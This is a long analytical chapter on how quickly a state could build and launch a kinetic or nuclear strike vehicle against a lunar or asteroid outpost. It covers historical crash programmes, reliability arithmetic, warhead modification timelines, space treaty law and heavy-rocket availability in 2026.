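Of all these missions, LCROSS (Lunar Crater Observation and Sensing Satellite) came closest to a strike on the Moon. It steered a heavy object, the empty upper stage of its launch rocket, into a chosen crater.

NASA had moved another probe, the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), to a larger rocket, which left room for a second spacecraft. On 10 April 2006, NASA announced that it had chosen LCROSS, for launch in October 2008 (NASA 2006). NASA's case study for training managers, *Lunar CRater Observation and Sensing Satellite (LCROSS)* (2010), gives the schedule as 29 months and the cost limit as $79 million. *Lcross Lunar Impactor* (Andrews 2010) gives the schedule as 31 months. Daniel Andrews, the project manager, told Spaceflight Now that the 1,000 kg limit on the craft's mass was "a hard number", since LCROSS was using the last of the rocket's capacity.

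A change in the Atlas V rocket's launch schedule delayed both craft. LCROSS launched on 18 June 2009, 38 months after NASA chose it, and hit the Moon on 9 October.

The engineers used a metal ring designed for attaching small satellites to large rockets as the spacecraft's frame. They copied electronic units from LRO and adapted software from earlier missions. Some of the instruments had previously been used on army tanks, in carpet recycling and to measure the engine temperatures of racing cars. All the instruments together took about 3% of the budget.

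The empty stage weighed about 2,400 kg. Anything that falls to the Moon from far away arrives at 2.4 km/s or more, so the impact energy was at least 6.8 billion joules, a little over 60% of that of DART, which weighed about 580 kg at impact. The upper stage that sends a spacecraft to the Moon is going there anyway, so a strike planner could get the same effect for almost no extra money beyond the cost of steering.

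LCROSS was in NASA's Class D, the class with the highest tolerance for risk. The team cut the number of formal reviews and held informal checks before those that remained. At Northrop Grumman, which built the spacecraft, the project manager asked his engineers how fast they could work, rather than the usual question of when the parts had to be ready. The lead propulsion engineer found a way to save six weeks, and the team eventually got eight weeks ahead of schedule.

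*Flight Operations for the LCROSS Lunar Impactor Mission* describes the problems that the savings caused in flight. During a vacuum chamber test, engineers had noticed that the heaters for some thruster valves might not switch on when they should. They fixed part of the problem, but the project could not afford to test it fully again. The fault returned on the first day in space, and controllers had to tilt the craft so that the Sun warmed the valves. A programming mistake in the radio also corrupted the measurements that navigators used to work out the craft's path.

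The worst failure came on day 65, when a gyroscope unit reported a fault for five milliseconds. The onboard software treated the unit as broken and switched to the star tracker, a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars. The star tracker's readings were noisy, and the software interpreted the noise as rotation, so the thrusters fired almost continuously for about a day while the craft was out of contact with Earth. By the time controllers noticed, the craft had burned 152 of its remaining 202 kg of propellant.

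The mission survived partly because managers had moved the launch from early to mid-June, when the flight needed less propellant. The spare propellant covered the loss on day 65. Managers made the move partly because engineers had learned, shortly before launch, that gas might leak from the empty upper stage and push the craft around. An earlier slip in the Atlas V schedule had also helped, because it gave engineers time to open a sealed and tested box and check the capacitor that worried the team most. Its failure could have ended the mission, but they found that it was fine.

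### USA-193 and Ramses

The quickest case is the destruction of USA-193, an American spy satellite that failed soon after its launch in December 2006. By early 2008 it was falling towards the Earth with a tank of toxic hydrazine fuel. On 14 February the US government announced that it would try to shoot the satellite down, and on 20 February a Navy cruiser hit it at a height of about 250 km. The missile was an SM-3, a missile-defence interceptor already in service on Navy ships, and its software took some weeks to modify.

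The United States did not begin from a standing start, because the SM-3 already existed and had taken years to develop. The missile also never enters orbit, and the Moon is about 1,500 times as far away as USA-193 was. The episode is useful mainly as evidence about D, because it shows that a government can decide on an unusual strike in space within weeks when the weapon is ready and the target is coming down on a known date.

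ESA's Ramses mission reuses a design instead of finished parts. The spacecraft is largely a copy of Hera, which ESA built to inspect the damage from DART's impact. ESA wants Ramses beside the asteroid Apophis when it passes close to the Earth on 13 April 2029. The agency began preparatory work in July 2024, before its member states had decided on full funding, and planned to launch in April 2028.

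ESA's plan for Ramses allows 45 months from the start of preparation to launch. Hera, which ESA selected in 2018, took just under five years from its approval by the member states in November 2019 to its launch in October 2024. In SMPAG's exercise, reusing an earlier design cut a rendezvous craft's schedule from five years to four, so ESA's plan is a little faster than SMPAG assumed. Copying a design saves less time than using finished parts, because a factory still has to make and test every unit. Ramses has not flown, so its dates show only what ESA considers possible.

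| Mission | Start | Launch | Months | What already existed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta 180 | Go-ahead, April 1985 | September 1986 | 17 | Seeker, engine, rocket | Nothing that prevented the hit |
| Delta 183 | February 1988 | March 1989 | 13 | Spares from two missions | Planned for 4 months; chip failure |
| Clementine | Approval, early 1992 | January 1994 | 22 | Sensors, computers, rocket | Unfinished software; lost the asteroid visit |
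| LCROSS | Selection, April 2006 | June 2009 | 38 | Frame, electronics, impactor | Lost three-quarters of its remaining propellant |
| USA-193 | Early 2008 | February 2008 | Under 2 | The whole interceptor | Nothing that prevented the hit |
| Ramses | Preparation, July 2024 | April 2028 (planned) | 45 | Hera's design | Not yet flown |

### Whether the speed carries over to a distant target

Most of the fast programmes had sponsors who knew what they wanted and did not change their minds. Delta 183 was the exception, and its launch date kept moving as its designers kept changing the mission. COMPLEX thought that a 36-month schedule could work for later planetary missions with fixed objectives, disciplined management, a proven rocket and funding that arrived on time, but not if the instruments needed substantial development.

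The other condition was that somebody had already developed the most difficult technology. An air-to-air missile was a good source of hardware for a collision at 2.9 km/s in low Earth orbit. To hit an asteroid, a state would need a camera and software that can pick out a faint point of light and steer towards it at 5 km/s or more. The United States has flown such a system on DART. A state without one would have to develop it or adapt it from a missile-defence interceptor, and that kind of software easily falls behind schedule, as it did on Clementine.

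The record looks less encouraging for more distant missions, mostly because they take longer. Delta 180's interceptor had to work for under three hours. LCROSS nearly failed on day 65, and Clementine failed about 100 days after launch. HAMMER's reference flight to Bennu lasts 740 days. If a rushed spacecraft had a 10% chance of a fatal fault in every 100 days, it would have only about a 46% chance of surviving 740 days.

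COMPLEX gave a similar warning about Clementine's success at the Moon. Lunar orbit is one of the milder environments in space, much like Earth orbit. Further out, temperatures become extreme, sunlight for solar panels can be weak and signals take minutes or hours to arrive. LCROSS recovered because controllers could communicate with it around the clock after they declared an emergency.

A long flight helps a team in a hurry because engineers can keep working on the software after launch and send it up by radio, which moves part of S into F. Clementine's team had to do some of this, and DART's team sent new thruster settings two weeks before impact. This works only if the hardware is sound and the software already on board can keep the spacecraft running until the update arrives.

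An asteroid 50 metres wide is much bigger than a rocket stage, but equipment on its surface might be only a few metres across, and the closing speed would be higher than Delta 180's. Delta 180's engines fired again for the final homing when the two craft were 60 km apart, about 21 seconds before they collided at 2.9 km/s. At HAMMER's 4.48 km/s, the same distance takes 13 seconds. Small disturbances can also push a spacecraft off course. Before LCROSS hit the Moon, its engineers calculated that ice evaporating from the empty upper stage could push it up to 400 metres off target. That error is tolerable when the target is the floor of a large crater, but it would probably mean missing an outpost.

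An asteroid has no radar reflector to make it easier to track, but unlike a missile it cannot change course. The machines on it could move or hide, and none of these programmes hit a target that was trying to evade interception.

For a kinetic strike on a known site on the Moon, two to two and a half years from authority to proceed to launch looks achievable. Clementine would have met that schedule with its extra months included, and LCROSS was on a similar one before its rocket was delayed. For an asteroid, there is little evidence that a mission could be ready in much less than NASA's usual three years. The strongest example is NEAR, which took 29 months but did not have to hit its target.

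### The price in reliability

One formula shows how many rough spacecraft a state would have to send in place of one reliable one. If each has a chance p of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n vehicles fail. With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93.75% with four vehicles and 96.9% with five, so it takes five to pass 95%.

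| Chance of success per vehicle | Vehicles needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.965 | 1 |

The last figure, the estimate for HAMMER, assumes perfect software and a perfect payload. Software caused much of the trouble in the crash programmes, ending Clementine's mission and nearly ending that of LCROSS. A rushed HAMMER would therefore be weakest in its software, and the estimate makes no allowance for software faults.

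The 0.25 comes from the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army's first effort to destroy a missile warhead by direct collision. According to The Space Review, the Army made four attempts in 1983 and 1984, and only the last one hit. Four tests are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that early attempts at a new kind of interception often miss. The missions in this section did much better, but they are a biased sample, because people write histories of crash programmes that worked and tend to forget the others.

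Copies of one design do not fail independently, so the formula needs a correction. If there is a chance c that the common design has a fatal mistake, it becomes

**(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)**

where p is now the chance that one vehicle succeeds if the design is sound. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, five vehicles give 87%. No number of vehicles can give more than 90%. The cure is to test the design longer or to give some of the vehicles different software, and either would take time or people that a crash programme lacks.

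The rocket's reliability also affects p. Delta 180 flew four months after another Delta failed, and the United States had also recently lost the shuttle Challenger and two reconnaissance satellites at launch. Putting several strike vehicles on one rocket would save money, but a single launch failure would destroy them all.

Whether speed is worth these drawbacks depends on the launch window. Clementine's schedule was about eight months shorter than the one COMPLEX preferred. Launch opportunities for the Moon come every month, so launching a strike there eight months sooner means arriving about eight months sooner. In NASA's asteroid exercise, a team that started in April 2024 would have finished in February 2026 on the short schedule and around October on the longer one. Either way, it would probably have waited for the launch in September 2027, so it could have used the extra months for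 testing without arriving later.

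## The payload, the certification and the permission to launch

LCROSS hit the Moon with an empty rocket stage, so nobody had to certify its payload. A state sending a nuclear device would need a second project alongside the spacecraft, with its own engineers, safety reviews and political approvals. This project, which includes getting permission to launch, is P in the formula.

### An inert mass

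The simplest payload is a block of metal, which the spacecraft's engineers treat as part of the structure. They check that it will survive the shaking of launch and that its weight sits where the rocket company expects. They do this while building the spacecraft, so P is close to zero.

The choice of metal matters a little. Barbee and colleagues considered depleted uranium for HAMMER because its density keeps a heavy payload small. But it is toxic and slightly radioactive, so safety officials would want to know where the dust would go if the rocket exploded. Steel takes up more room but avoids that problem.

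Conventional explosive would add little, because an impactor at HAMMER's speed already carries more than twice the energy of its own weight in TNT. The main reason to carry explosive would be to throw out fragments in case of a near miss, which is why Delta 180 still carried a warhead.

Barbee and colleagues prefer a kinetic impactor whenever it can do the job. A strike planner would have another reason to prefer one, because it needs fewer approvals. The case for a nuclear device is strongest if the machines are deep underground, or if nobody knows exactly where they are.

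### A warhead from the stockpile

Every nuclear device in existence began as a weapon. Koplow (2019) points out in *Exoatmospheric Plowshares* that a state would have to take one from its active stockpile or from a reserve of retired warheads. The US Department of Energy had planned to dismantle some warheads but has kept them for possible use against an asteroid. Even a new type of device would probably come from the same laboratories and factories as existing weapons.

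Studies of asteroid defence assume the use of existing nuclear devices, and *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* reports that they found no need for a new design against the most probable threats. The studies also assume that the device would work normally on arrival. Jan Osburg, the RAND Corporation engineer who wrote that part of the paper, doubts that assumption. Engineers designed these warheads for missile flights of less than an hour. On the way to an asteroid, a warhead would spend months or years in weightlessness, radiation and extreme temperatures.

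A heated and shielded container might solve much of the problem without any change to the warhead. If it did not, engineers would have to modify the warhead, and past American modifications give a rough idea of how long that takes. The dates below come from US government announcements. The first three programmes are timed from when officials approved full engineering work, and the last two from when the government announced the weapon.

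| Programme | Start | First unit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-12, a refurbished bomb | February 2012 | November 2021 | 9 years 9 months |
| W88 Alt 370, changes to a submarine warhead | Late 2012 | July 2021 | Under 9 years |
| W80-4, a warhead for a new cruise missile | Early 2019 | 2027 (planned) | About 8 years |
| W76-2, a variant of a submarine warhead | February 2018 | February 2019 | 1 year |
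| B61-13, a variant of the B61-12 | October 2023 | May 2025 | 19 months |

The two quick programmes made limited changes to a weapon already in production, while the three slow ones replaced many ageing parts in weapons that have to last for decades. In 2019, for example, the NNSA delayed the B61-12 by well over a year because it doubted that some capacitors would last the bomb's service life. A strike vehicle's warhead has to last only a few years, so its engineers might have accepted the original parts.

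The W80-4 is the closest comparison, since it fits an existing warhead to a new missile. The comparison is loose, though, because the air force is developing the missile at the same time, so the warhead team had no reason to finish years before the missile was ready.

A limited change to a warhead would take one to two years, which would fit inside almost any schedule for building a deep-space craft. A modification on the scale of the B61-12, which took 117 months, would delay HAMMER, whose spacecraft would be ready after 64. With a 25-month flight, the mission would take 142 months, or almost 12 years, instead of 89 months. A government in a hurry would probably send the warhead unchanged and risk its failure, or send a block of metal instead.

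### Fitting the payload late

Under the plan for HAMMER, the payload would be nearly independent of the spacecraft, with its own batteries, control electronics and target-finding camera. Simple connections between the two would let technicians fit the device late without delaying the spacecraft, and each agency would know which half it was responsible for.

A government could also delay choosing the payload. Suppose that the warhead work takes 19 months, as it did for the B61-13, and that technicians install the device six months before launch. On HAMMER's 64-month schedule, the government could then wait until month 39 to order the work. If permission never came, the technicians would install the inert mass and the launch date would not change.

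The drawback of this flexibility is that the inert version of HAMMER would also have to meet the strict reliability standard that the nuclear option imposed. A state that ruled out the nuclear option on the first day could build a less reliable craft and launch it sooner. Late installation is also only a design goal, and a fault that appeared when the two halves were first joined would leave little time for repairs before launch.

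### Safety at the launch site

Armed forces normally fit warheads to missiles at guarded, purpose-built bases, but heavy rockets mostly fly from sites that also launch commercial satellites. A nuclear payload would need secure storage, armed guards and a route to the pad. Because nobody would have flown that payload on that rocket before, the combination would also need a safety review, separate from any review of the rocket itself.

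The American precedent is old and not encouraging. In July 1962 a Thor rocket carrying a nuclear test device caught fire on its pad on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The safety officer ordered the rocket destroyed, which contaminated the pad with plutonium. Crews had to clean and rebuild the pad, and the high-altitude tests did not resume until October. A second rocket and warhead would have been of little use while the pad was out of service.

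The modern rules most relevant to launching a nuclear warhead are those for nuclear-powered spacecraft, such as the plutonium-powered Mars rovers. A US presidential memorandum of August 2019 sorts these launches into three tiers by risk and requires the president to approve the riskiest. It does not cover weapons, but a president would have to approve the launch of a warhead anyway. SMPAG's draft plan allows weeks to months for launch approval, which looks optimistic for a nuclear payload.

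Other countries have an interest in the result too. The legal working group of SMPAG (2021) explains that, under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state has to pay for any damage its space object does on the ground, even if it was not at fault.

### What the treaties forbid

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other manner. A strike vehicle on a one-way trip might avoid all three prohibitions. Koplow, who has served on SMPAG's legal group, examines each one.

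The ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit is easy to obey if the rocket sends the craft straight out. A nuclear version of HAMMER would break the ban if it made its checks near the Earth, so it would have to skip them or make them on the way out. Even on an ordinary deep-space launch, the rocket often coasts part of the way round the Earth before its last burn, and lawyers disagree about whether a partial orbit breaks the ban.

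Lawyers generally agree that the ban on installing weapons does not cover one that only passes through space, as a long-range missile's warhead does. By the same reasoning, the ban would not cover a device that exploded on arrival. A device that landed and waited would be harder to justify, and harder still if the craft had to drill a hole for it or anchor it to the ground.

The ban on stationing is the vaguest, because the treaty does not define the word. In September 1968 Italy told the United Nations that a nuclear weapon aboard a probe heading for deep space was not "stationed" there. A month later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the states with the most experience of launching things into space, took the opposite view. Their reading would make a one-way nuclear strike illegal from the moment it left the Earth. No court has settled the point. The Moon Agreement of 1979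 expressly bans sending a nuclear weapon towards the Moon, but Koplow counted only 18 parties to it, none of them a major space power.

In planetary defence there is also an argument over whether a device meant for an asteroid is a weapon. Koplow and SMPAG both conclude that it is, whatever its purpose, because otherwise any state could orbit warheads and call them asteroid defences. Someone attacking an outpost could not argue that their device was not a weapon.

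The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is stricter, because it bans the explosion itself, however the device got there. SMPAG's lawyers conclude that it prohibits nuclear planetary defence. The treaty binds only its parties, and China and France never joined, though both later signed a wider test ban that has not entered into force. The American government also held from the start that the treaty did not apply to war. In September 1963 President Kennedy assured Senate leaders that it would not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies. In the American view, therefore, the treaty's limits on an asteroid mission would not apply to a wartime strike on an outpost.

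A third treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, limits who could take part by barring nuclear-armed states from handing their devices, or control over them, to anyone else. A state without warheads could not borrow one, and a coalition could not simply put one member's warhead on another member's spacecraft.

The treaties hardly restrict an inert strike vehicle. SMPAG found that kinetic impactors raise few special legal problems. The Outer Space Treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but the dominant reading takes "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, which could allow a strike in self-defence. The treaty also bans testing weapons of any type on celestial bodies, so a state that wanted to rehearse a strike on a real asteroid would have to present it as a planetary defence test, which DART actually was.

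### Legal ways out, and how long they take

A state can withdraw from either of the two main treaties, with three months' notice for the 1963 treaty and a year's notice for the Outer Space Treaty. A government that gave notice on the first day would be free of both long before it could finish building an interceptor, but the notice would also reveal its intentions to the world, including whoever ran the outpost.

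A state could instead ask the United Nations Security Council to authorise the strike, which the Council can do even if another treaty forbids it. Any of the five permanent members could veto the request. All five might fear an outpost run by a rogue AI, but a member would probably veto a strike if a company in its country had built the AI or if its government hoped to regain control of it. The General Assembly could recommend a strike but could not override a treaty.

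International law also excuses some illegal acts, and SMPAG's lawyers considered how far three of these excuses would stretch.

- Distress covers an act that is the only reasonable way to save lives.
- Necessity covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
- Consent covers an act that the affected states have agreed to, but a state that objected or stayed silent could still complain.

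The legal excuse of necessity is a poor fit for an attack on an outpost. It applies only if there is no other way to avert the peril, so it would not cover a nuclear device if an inert mass would destroy the machines. The peril must also be imminent, but a vehicle that takes two years to arrive has to leave while the peril is still two years off. The excuse is weaker then than it will be once it is too late to launch.

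### The 2019 exercise

The best-known illustration of political delay is an exercise run at the 2019 Planetary Defense Conference, a regular meeting of asteroid specialists. In the fictional scenario, an asteroid 140 to 220 metres wide was due to hit Denver in April 2027. The organisers wrote the events in advance and released them day by day.

By 30 December 2021 in the scenario, a scout spacecraft had confirmed the target. Space agencies were preparing six kinetic impactor missions, and NASA was building a spacecraft to fly alongside the asteroid and observe it. According to the mock press release *Asteroid Predicted to Impact Near Denver, Colorado on April 29, 2027* (2019), engineers were designing the observer so that it might also carry a nuclear device, while the United States assessed the political and treaty consequences of launching one. In *Closeup Images Reveal Asteroid 2019 PDC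 Headed for Denver Area*, Chodas (2019) told participants that the nuclear option was controversial at home and abroad.

The scenario then jumped 32 months, to 3 September 2024. Three of the impactors had hit, and the first had unexpectedly broken off a fragment 50 to 80 metres wide that was still on course for the Earth. No one had sent a nuclear device because, according to *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019), the controversy "was not resolved in time". In the next press release, *Asteroid Fragment Remains on Impact Trajectory Following Deflection Campaign* (2019), world leaders were still assessing the treaty consequences of launching a nuclear device.

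Approval might not have helped. The observer that NASA had built to be able to carry the device failed on the way, and any device aboard would have been lost with it. The craft that did reach the asteroid was a converted science probe whose plans did not include a warhead.

The controversy also delayed only the nuclear part of the campaign, and the kinetic impactors launched on schedule. A strike planner could likewise launch kinetic impactors while the argument over the nuclear vehicle continued.

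With a fragment still approaching, the specialists drew up emergency nuclear missions that would launch between 152 and 336 days after preparations began. The launch dates imply that preparations would start in late October 2024, which seems to leave seven weeks for a political decision that had not been made in the previous 32 months. Brent Barbee, the slides' lead author, wrote a year later in *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* that preparing a rocket tends to take at least a couple of years. The emergency plan would have required a faster political decision and faster launch preparation than anyone had shown to be possible.

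None of this is a forecast, since the organisers chose the outcome. Two years earlier, in the 2017 exercise, they chose the opposite one, and the device was launched after much debate, according to the Planetary Defense Conference's *Rendezvous Spacecraft Reaches Asteroid 2017 PDC* (2017). In the scenario, leaders were still deciding whether to use the device in June 2023, after it had arrived. By February 2024 they had used it and the asteroid would miss Earth, according to Chodas (2017), in *Nuclear Explosive Device Detonated Near Asteroid*.

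The 2017 leaders saved time by separating permission to launch from permission to detonate, so they could debate the second during the flight. A strike planner could do the same, and the craft could examine the outpost before anyone decided whether to detonate. But Koplow thinks a craft that flies alongside its target and waits for orders might count as "stationing" a weapon in space. It is also a rendezvous craft, which takes longer to build than a flyby craft.

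### Whether a war would sweep the delays away

A government that believed an outpost threatened its survival might ignore most of these obstacles. There is some evidence for this. The United States decided to shoot down USA-193 within weeks. The NNSA produced the first W76-2 a year after the government announced it, and the crews on Johnston Island were launching nuclear tests again three months after a fire contaminated their pad. Kennedy's assurance to the Senate suggests that at least one government would not consider itself bound by the test ban in a war.

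But none of these examples covers the whole problem of sending a nuclear payload beyond Earth orbit on a new carrier. The missile that hit USA-193 was not nuclear and was already in service. The NNSA made the W76-2 for a submarine missile that had carried the same family of warhead for decades. The Johnston Island tests took place before either treaty existed.

Urgency can shorten a debate and persuade officials to accept a warhead that might not survive the journey, but it cannot make other nuclear powers comfortable with a warhead on a rocket. Alexis Blanc, a political scientist at RAND who contributed to *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense*, warns that nuclear activity in space can look like preparation for an attack even when its purpose is defensive. For its own safety, a government might spend months reassuring its rivals, whatever the law required. The Arms Control Association's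 *Planetary Defense* predicts "enormous political, legal, and technical obstacles" even for a mission to save humanity from an asteroid.

The more serious doubt is whether the urgency would come early enough. NASA reported that many participants in the 2024 exercise wanted information about the asteroid as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the risk was clearer. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) argues that the scare over the asteroid 2024 YR4 exposed a lack of clear guidance on who has the mandate to act and what approvals they would need. An outpost might similarly grow for years before it alarmed a government enough to override legal objections.

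Governments could settle some of this in advance. Green, in an article also called *Planetary Defense*, proposes a strictly limited form of legal preparedness for nuclear missions against asteroids. Governments could also prepare the technical work by testing a warhead's container in deep-space conditions without a warhead in it and by agreeing on launch-site procedures. That would cost little compared with a spacecraft, and the political decision would then be the only part of P that had to wait for an actual target.

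## Heavy rockets in service and how soon one can be had

A state with a payload ready and permission to launch it still needs a heavy-lift rocket, one that can send several tonnes or more away from the Earth. The time to get one is R in the formula. For a single strike vehicle, R seldom determines the launch date, because factories already build these rockets for other customers, while the spacecraft still has to be designed. Brent Barbee estimates that preparing a rocket takes at least a couple of years, compared with NASA's three years for a flyby craft and 64 months for HAMMER. If the government orders the rocket and the spacecraft on the first day, the rocket should be ready first.

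This assumes that one rocket is enough and that the chosen type is still flying when the spacecraft is finished. Either assumption could be wrong. A salvo of five could use as many rockets as a factory builds in its best year, and in November 2026 two of the four American heavy rockets were out of service.

### Six rockets in late 2026

Falcon Heavy, which SpaceX builds from three Falcon 9 first stages and one upper stage, was the easiest American rocket to get. It made its 14th flight on 1 October 2026, carrying a satellite for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency. According to Spaceflight Now's *Falcon Heavy to fly its first mission for U.S. spy satellite agency* (2026), the two side boosters had flown a month earlier, and the centre core was new and SpaceX planned to throw it away. No Falcon Heavy has failed since the first flight in February 2018.

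Vulcan belongs to United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. ULA lost 40 Amazon internet satellites on the rocket's fifth flight, on 15 November 2026. According to *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* (2026), the first stage produced too little thrust from just after liftoff, and the upper stage could not make up the difference.

Blue Origin's New Glenn had not flown since April. On 28 May one exploded during an engine test and wrecked the rocket's only launch pad. Blue Origin had planned eight to twelve launches in 2026, according to *Blue Origin adding second pad to Cape Canaveral launch complex*, and after the explosion it hoped to launch one more by the end of the year. The trade site NASASpaceflight called that schedule tight because much of the equipment for the rebuilt pad was not yet visible in October, according to The Vanguard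 USA's *Blue Origin rebuilds LC-36 pad for New Glenn return*.

The largest American rocket in regular government use is NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), which flew in 2022 and again in 2026. NASA has assigned every SLS to Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The next flight, Artemis III, will stay in low Earth orbit to test docking with commercial lunar landers, and NASA plans a Moon landing for 2028. SLS is also due to get a new upper stage, the Centaur V, which ULA makes for Vulcan. A president could take an SLS for a strike, but that would delay the Moon landing. SLS has only launched the Orion crew capsule, so a strike vehicle would need a new adapter and a nose fairing.

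China's heavy rocket in service is the Long March 5, which launched the Chang'e 5 and 6 Moon probes. The Long March 10, which is to carry Chinese astronauts to the Moon by 2030, is still in development.

| Rocket | Flights | Recent pace | Payload | Status and stock | Order to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy | 14, none lost | 5 in 2023, none in 2025, 3 in 2026 by October | About 15 t at a C3 of 0, if SpaceX recovers no boosters | Flying; needs a new centre core each time | 9–21 months for the latest flight |
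| SLS | 2 | One in over three years; NASA wants about one a year | 27 t towards the Moon | All assigned to Artemis | Not for sale |
| Vulcan | 5, one lost | 2 in 2024, 1 in 2025, 2 in 2026 | About 12 t towards the Moon | Grounded; another rocket already assembled in October | About 2 years for military missions |
| New Glenn | 3 | 2 in 2025, 1 in 2026 | About 7 t towards the Moon | Grounded; pad under repair | 33 months for NASA's ESCAPADE probes |
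| Long March 5 | Over 15 by the end of 2025, one lost | A few a year | About 8 t towards the Moon | In service; stock not public | Not public |
| Long March 10 | None in its lunar version | None yet | 27 t towards the Moon (planned) | First flight planned for 2027 | Not yet available |

Most of the payload figures are the makers' own. Falcon Heavy's comes from NASA's public performance tool, and Long March 5's is roughly the mass of Chang'e 6, which it launched in 2024. Reaching the Moon takes slightly less energy than escaping the Earth, so the other rockets would carry somewhat less at a C3 of zero, and much less to an asteroid that needs a C3 of 30 or 40.

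### How long an order takes

Most published intervals between ordering a rocket and launching it reflect the payload's schedule. NASA chose Falcon Heavy in July 2021 for Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, and launched the probe 39 months later, on a date that depended on the positions of the planets. The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope launched 49 months after NASA ordered its rocket, because the telescope took that long to build.

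The October spy satellite is a better guide to how long it takes to get the rocket itself. Spaceflight Now reported that the government ordered the launch in 2025, so the order came 9 to 21 months before liftoff. The military usually orders launches about two years ahead, which agrees with Barbee's estimate.

Most of that time goes into building the parts and fitting the launch into the company's schedule. Assembling the rocket takes months at most. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) gives the dates for the Vulcan that failed. Technicians lifted its first stage onto the launch platform on 14 May and added the upper stage four days later. They ran fuelling tests on the pad in August, attached the six solid-fuel boosters in the autumn and moved the satellites to the rocket on 21 October. This six-month process probably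 took longer than usual, because the assembly building was new, this version of Vulcan had never flown, and ULA was waiting for an investigation to finish.

Another Vulcan already stood assembled in ULA's older building. A government that seized a rocket at that stage could save most of the order time, but only if the rocket suited the mission. This one probably did not, because it was for another load of Amazon satellites, for which ULA had introduced a shorter upper stage designed for low Earth orbit.

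Because of small changes like this, a planner should choose the rocket early. A late switch, even to another version of the same rocket, could mean redesigning the spacecraft.

### Certification and what a government could waive

The US Space Force, which buys the launches, does not normally put its most valuable satellites on a rocket it has not certified. To certify one, its engineers examine the design, the factory and the data from early flights, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The military's rules for new rockets let a company choose how to earn certification, but a company that relies on only one or two flights has to open more of its engineering to inspection than one with a long record.

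The Air Force, which certified rockets before the Space Force existed, certified Falcon Heavy in June 2018, four months after its first flight and before its second. Vulcan needed two flights, in January and October 2024, and a booster lost its nozzle on the second. The Space Force announced Vulcan's certification on 26 March 2025, though Tribou's *Space Force won’t launch Vulcan rockets until booster problem solved* dates it to April. Vulcan had been due to fly in 2019, so a planner who had counted on it would have waited about six years for a certified rocket.

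New Glenn had flown three times by October 2026 but was not yet certified. Only ULA and SpaceX then had certified rockets, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *ULA sets Nov. 13 Vulcan return to flight with Amazon Leo* (2026). Bloomberg's *ULA Vulcan Rocket Launches With Its First Amazon Leo Payload* (2026) lists Blue Origin among the companies approved for the most sensitive missions. The two accounts are compatible because Blue Origin won a share of the military's launch contracts in April 2025 but cannot fly those missions until the Space Force certifies New Glenn.

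A government could waive certification, since it is the buyer's own rule and other buyers do without it. Amazon put its satellites on Vulcan while the Space Force was still holding back its own, and NASA sent the two ESCAPADE probes towards Mars on New Glenn's second flight. A government in a hurry could also drop the extra inspections that the Space Force pays for on each important mission, but it could not drop the safety review of a nuclear payload.

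The Space Force's pause in Vulcan launches in 2026 shows how much time a waiver might save. On 12 February, a nozzle failed on the rocket's fourth flight, as one had on an earlier flight. Vulcan delivered its payload both times, including the military satellites on the fourth flight. The Space Force still paused its launches on Vulcan, and Colonel Eric Zarybnisky, who manages its launch purchases, expected "a many-months process", according to *US Space Force pauses national security launches on ULA Vulcan rocket*. A president who believed an outpost was growing on the Moon could have overruled him and launched within weeks if a rocket was ready.

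That would have been a gamble on an immature rocket. In November the redesigned nozzles worked, but Vulcan failed for another reason. ULA's preliminary finding was that the rocket had not fed enough fuel to its main engines (The Vanguard USA, *ULA Ties Vulcan Failure to Fuel Supply, Not BE-4 Engines*, 2026). Nine months of work on the boosters had not addressed that fault. The delay therefore improved safety less than the Space Force probably hoped, but trouble on three of Vulcan's five flights also explains why officials hesitate. A state that had spent three years on one strike vehicle would have good reason to prefer Falcon Heavy, even if it meant waiting longer.

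### Moving to the front of the queue

The American government could put a strike vehicle ahead of other customers' launches under two laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders. The law on commercial launches normally protects a customer's place at a government launch site, but it makes an exception for "imperative national need".

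In practice the Space Force has used its contracts instead, and in October 2026 it moved six missions from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026), the missions moved to Falcon Heavy included a missile-warning satellite and a set of payloads with an experiment in monitoring the space between the Earth and the Moon. In exchange, ULA received six later missions that had been SpaceX's, as UA.News' *ULA plans Vulcan return on November 13 with 40 Amazon Leo satellites* explains. Nobody had to cancel a contract or go to court, so a government could probably repeat the swap for a strike vehicle.

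The swap was not especially fast. The head of the Space Force's purchasing command disclosed the changes on 21 October, more than eight months after Vulcan stopped flying in February. The command had recently made at least one similar change, moving the last satellite of a GPS series to SpaceX. An emergency order would go faster, but the displaced satellites would need other rockets, and in late 2026 there were few.

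Priority also works better when the queue of rockets is long. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, many of them carrying its own Starlink satellites, so the government could take one and delay an internet satellite by a week or two. But Falcon 9 is too small to send an 8-tonne interceptor to an asteroid. Falcon Heavy flew three times in the first ten months of 2026, each time carrying a large satellite that had taken years to build. Taking one of these rockets could delay a missile-warning satellite, which a government at war might need just as much.

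### Why five launches are harder than one

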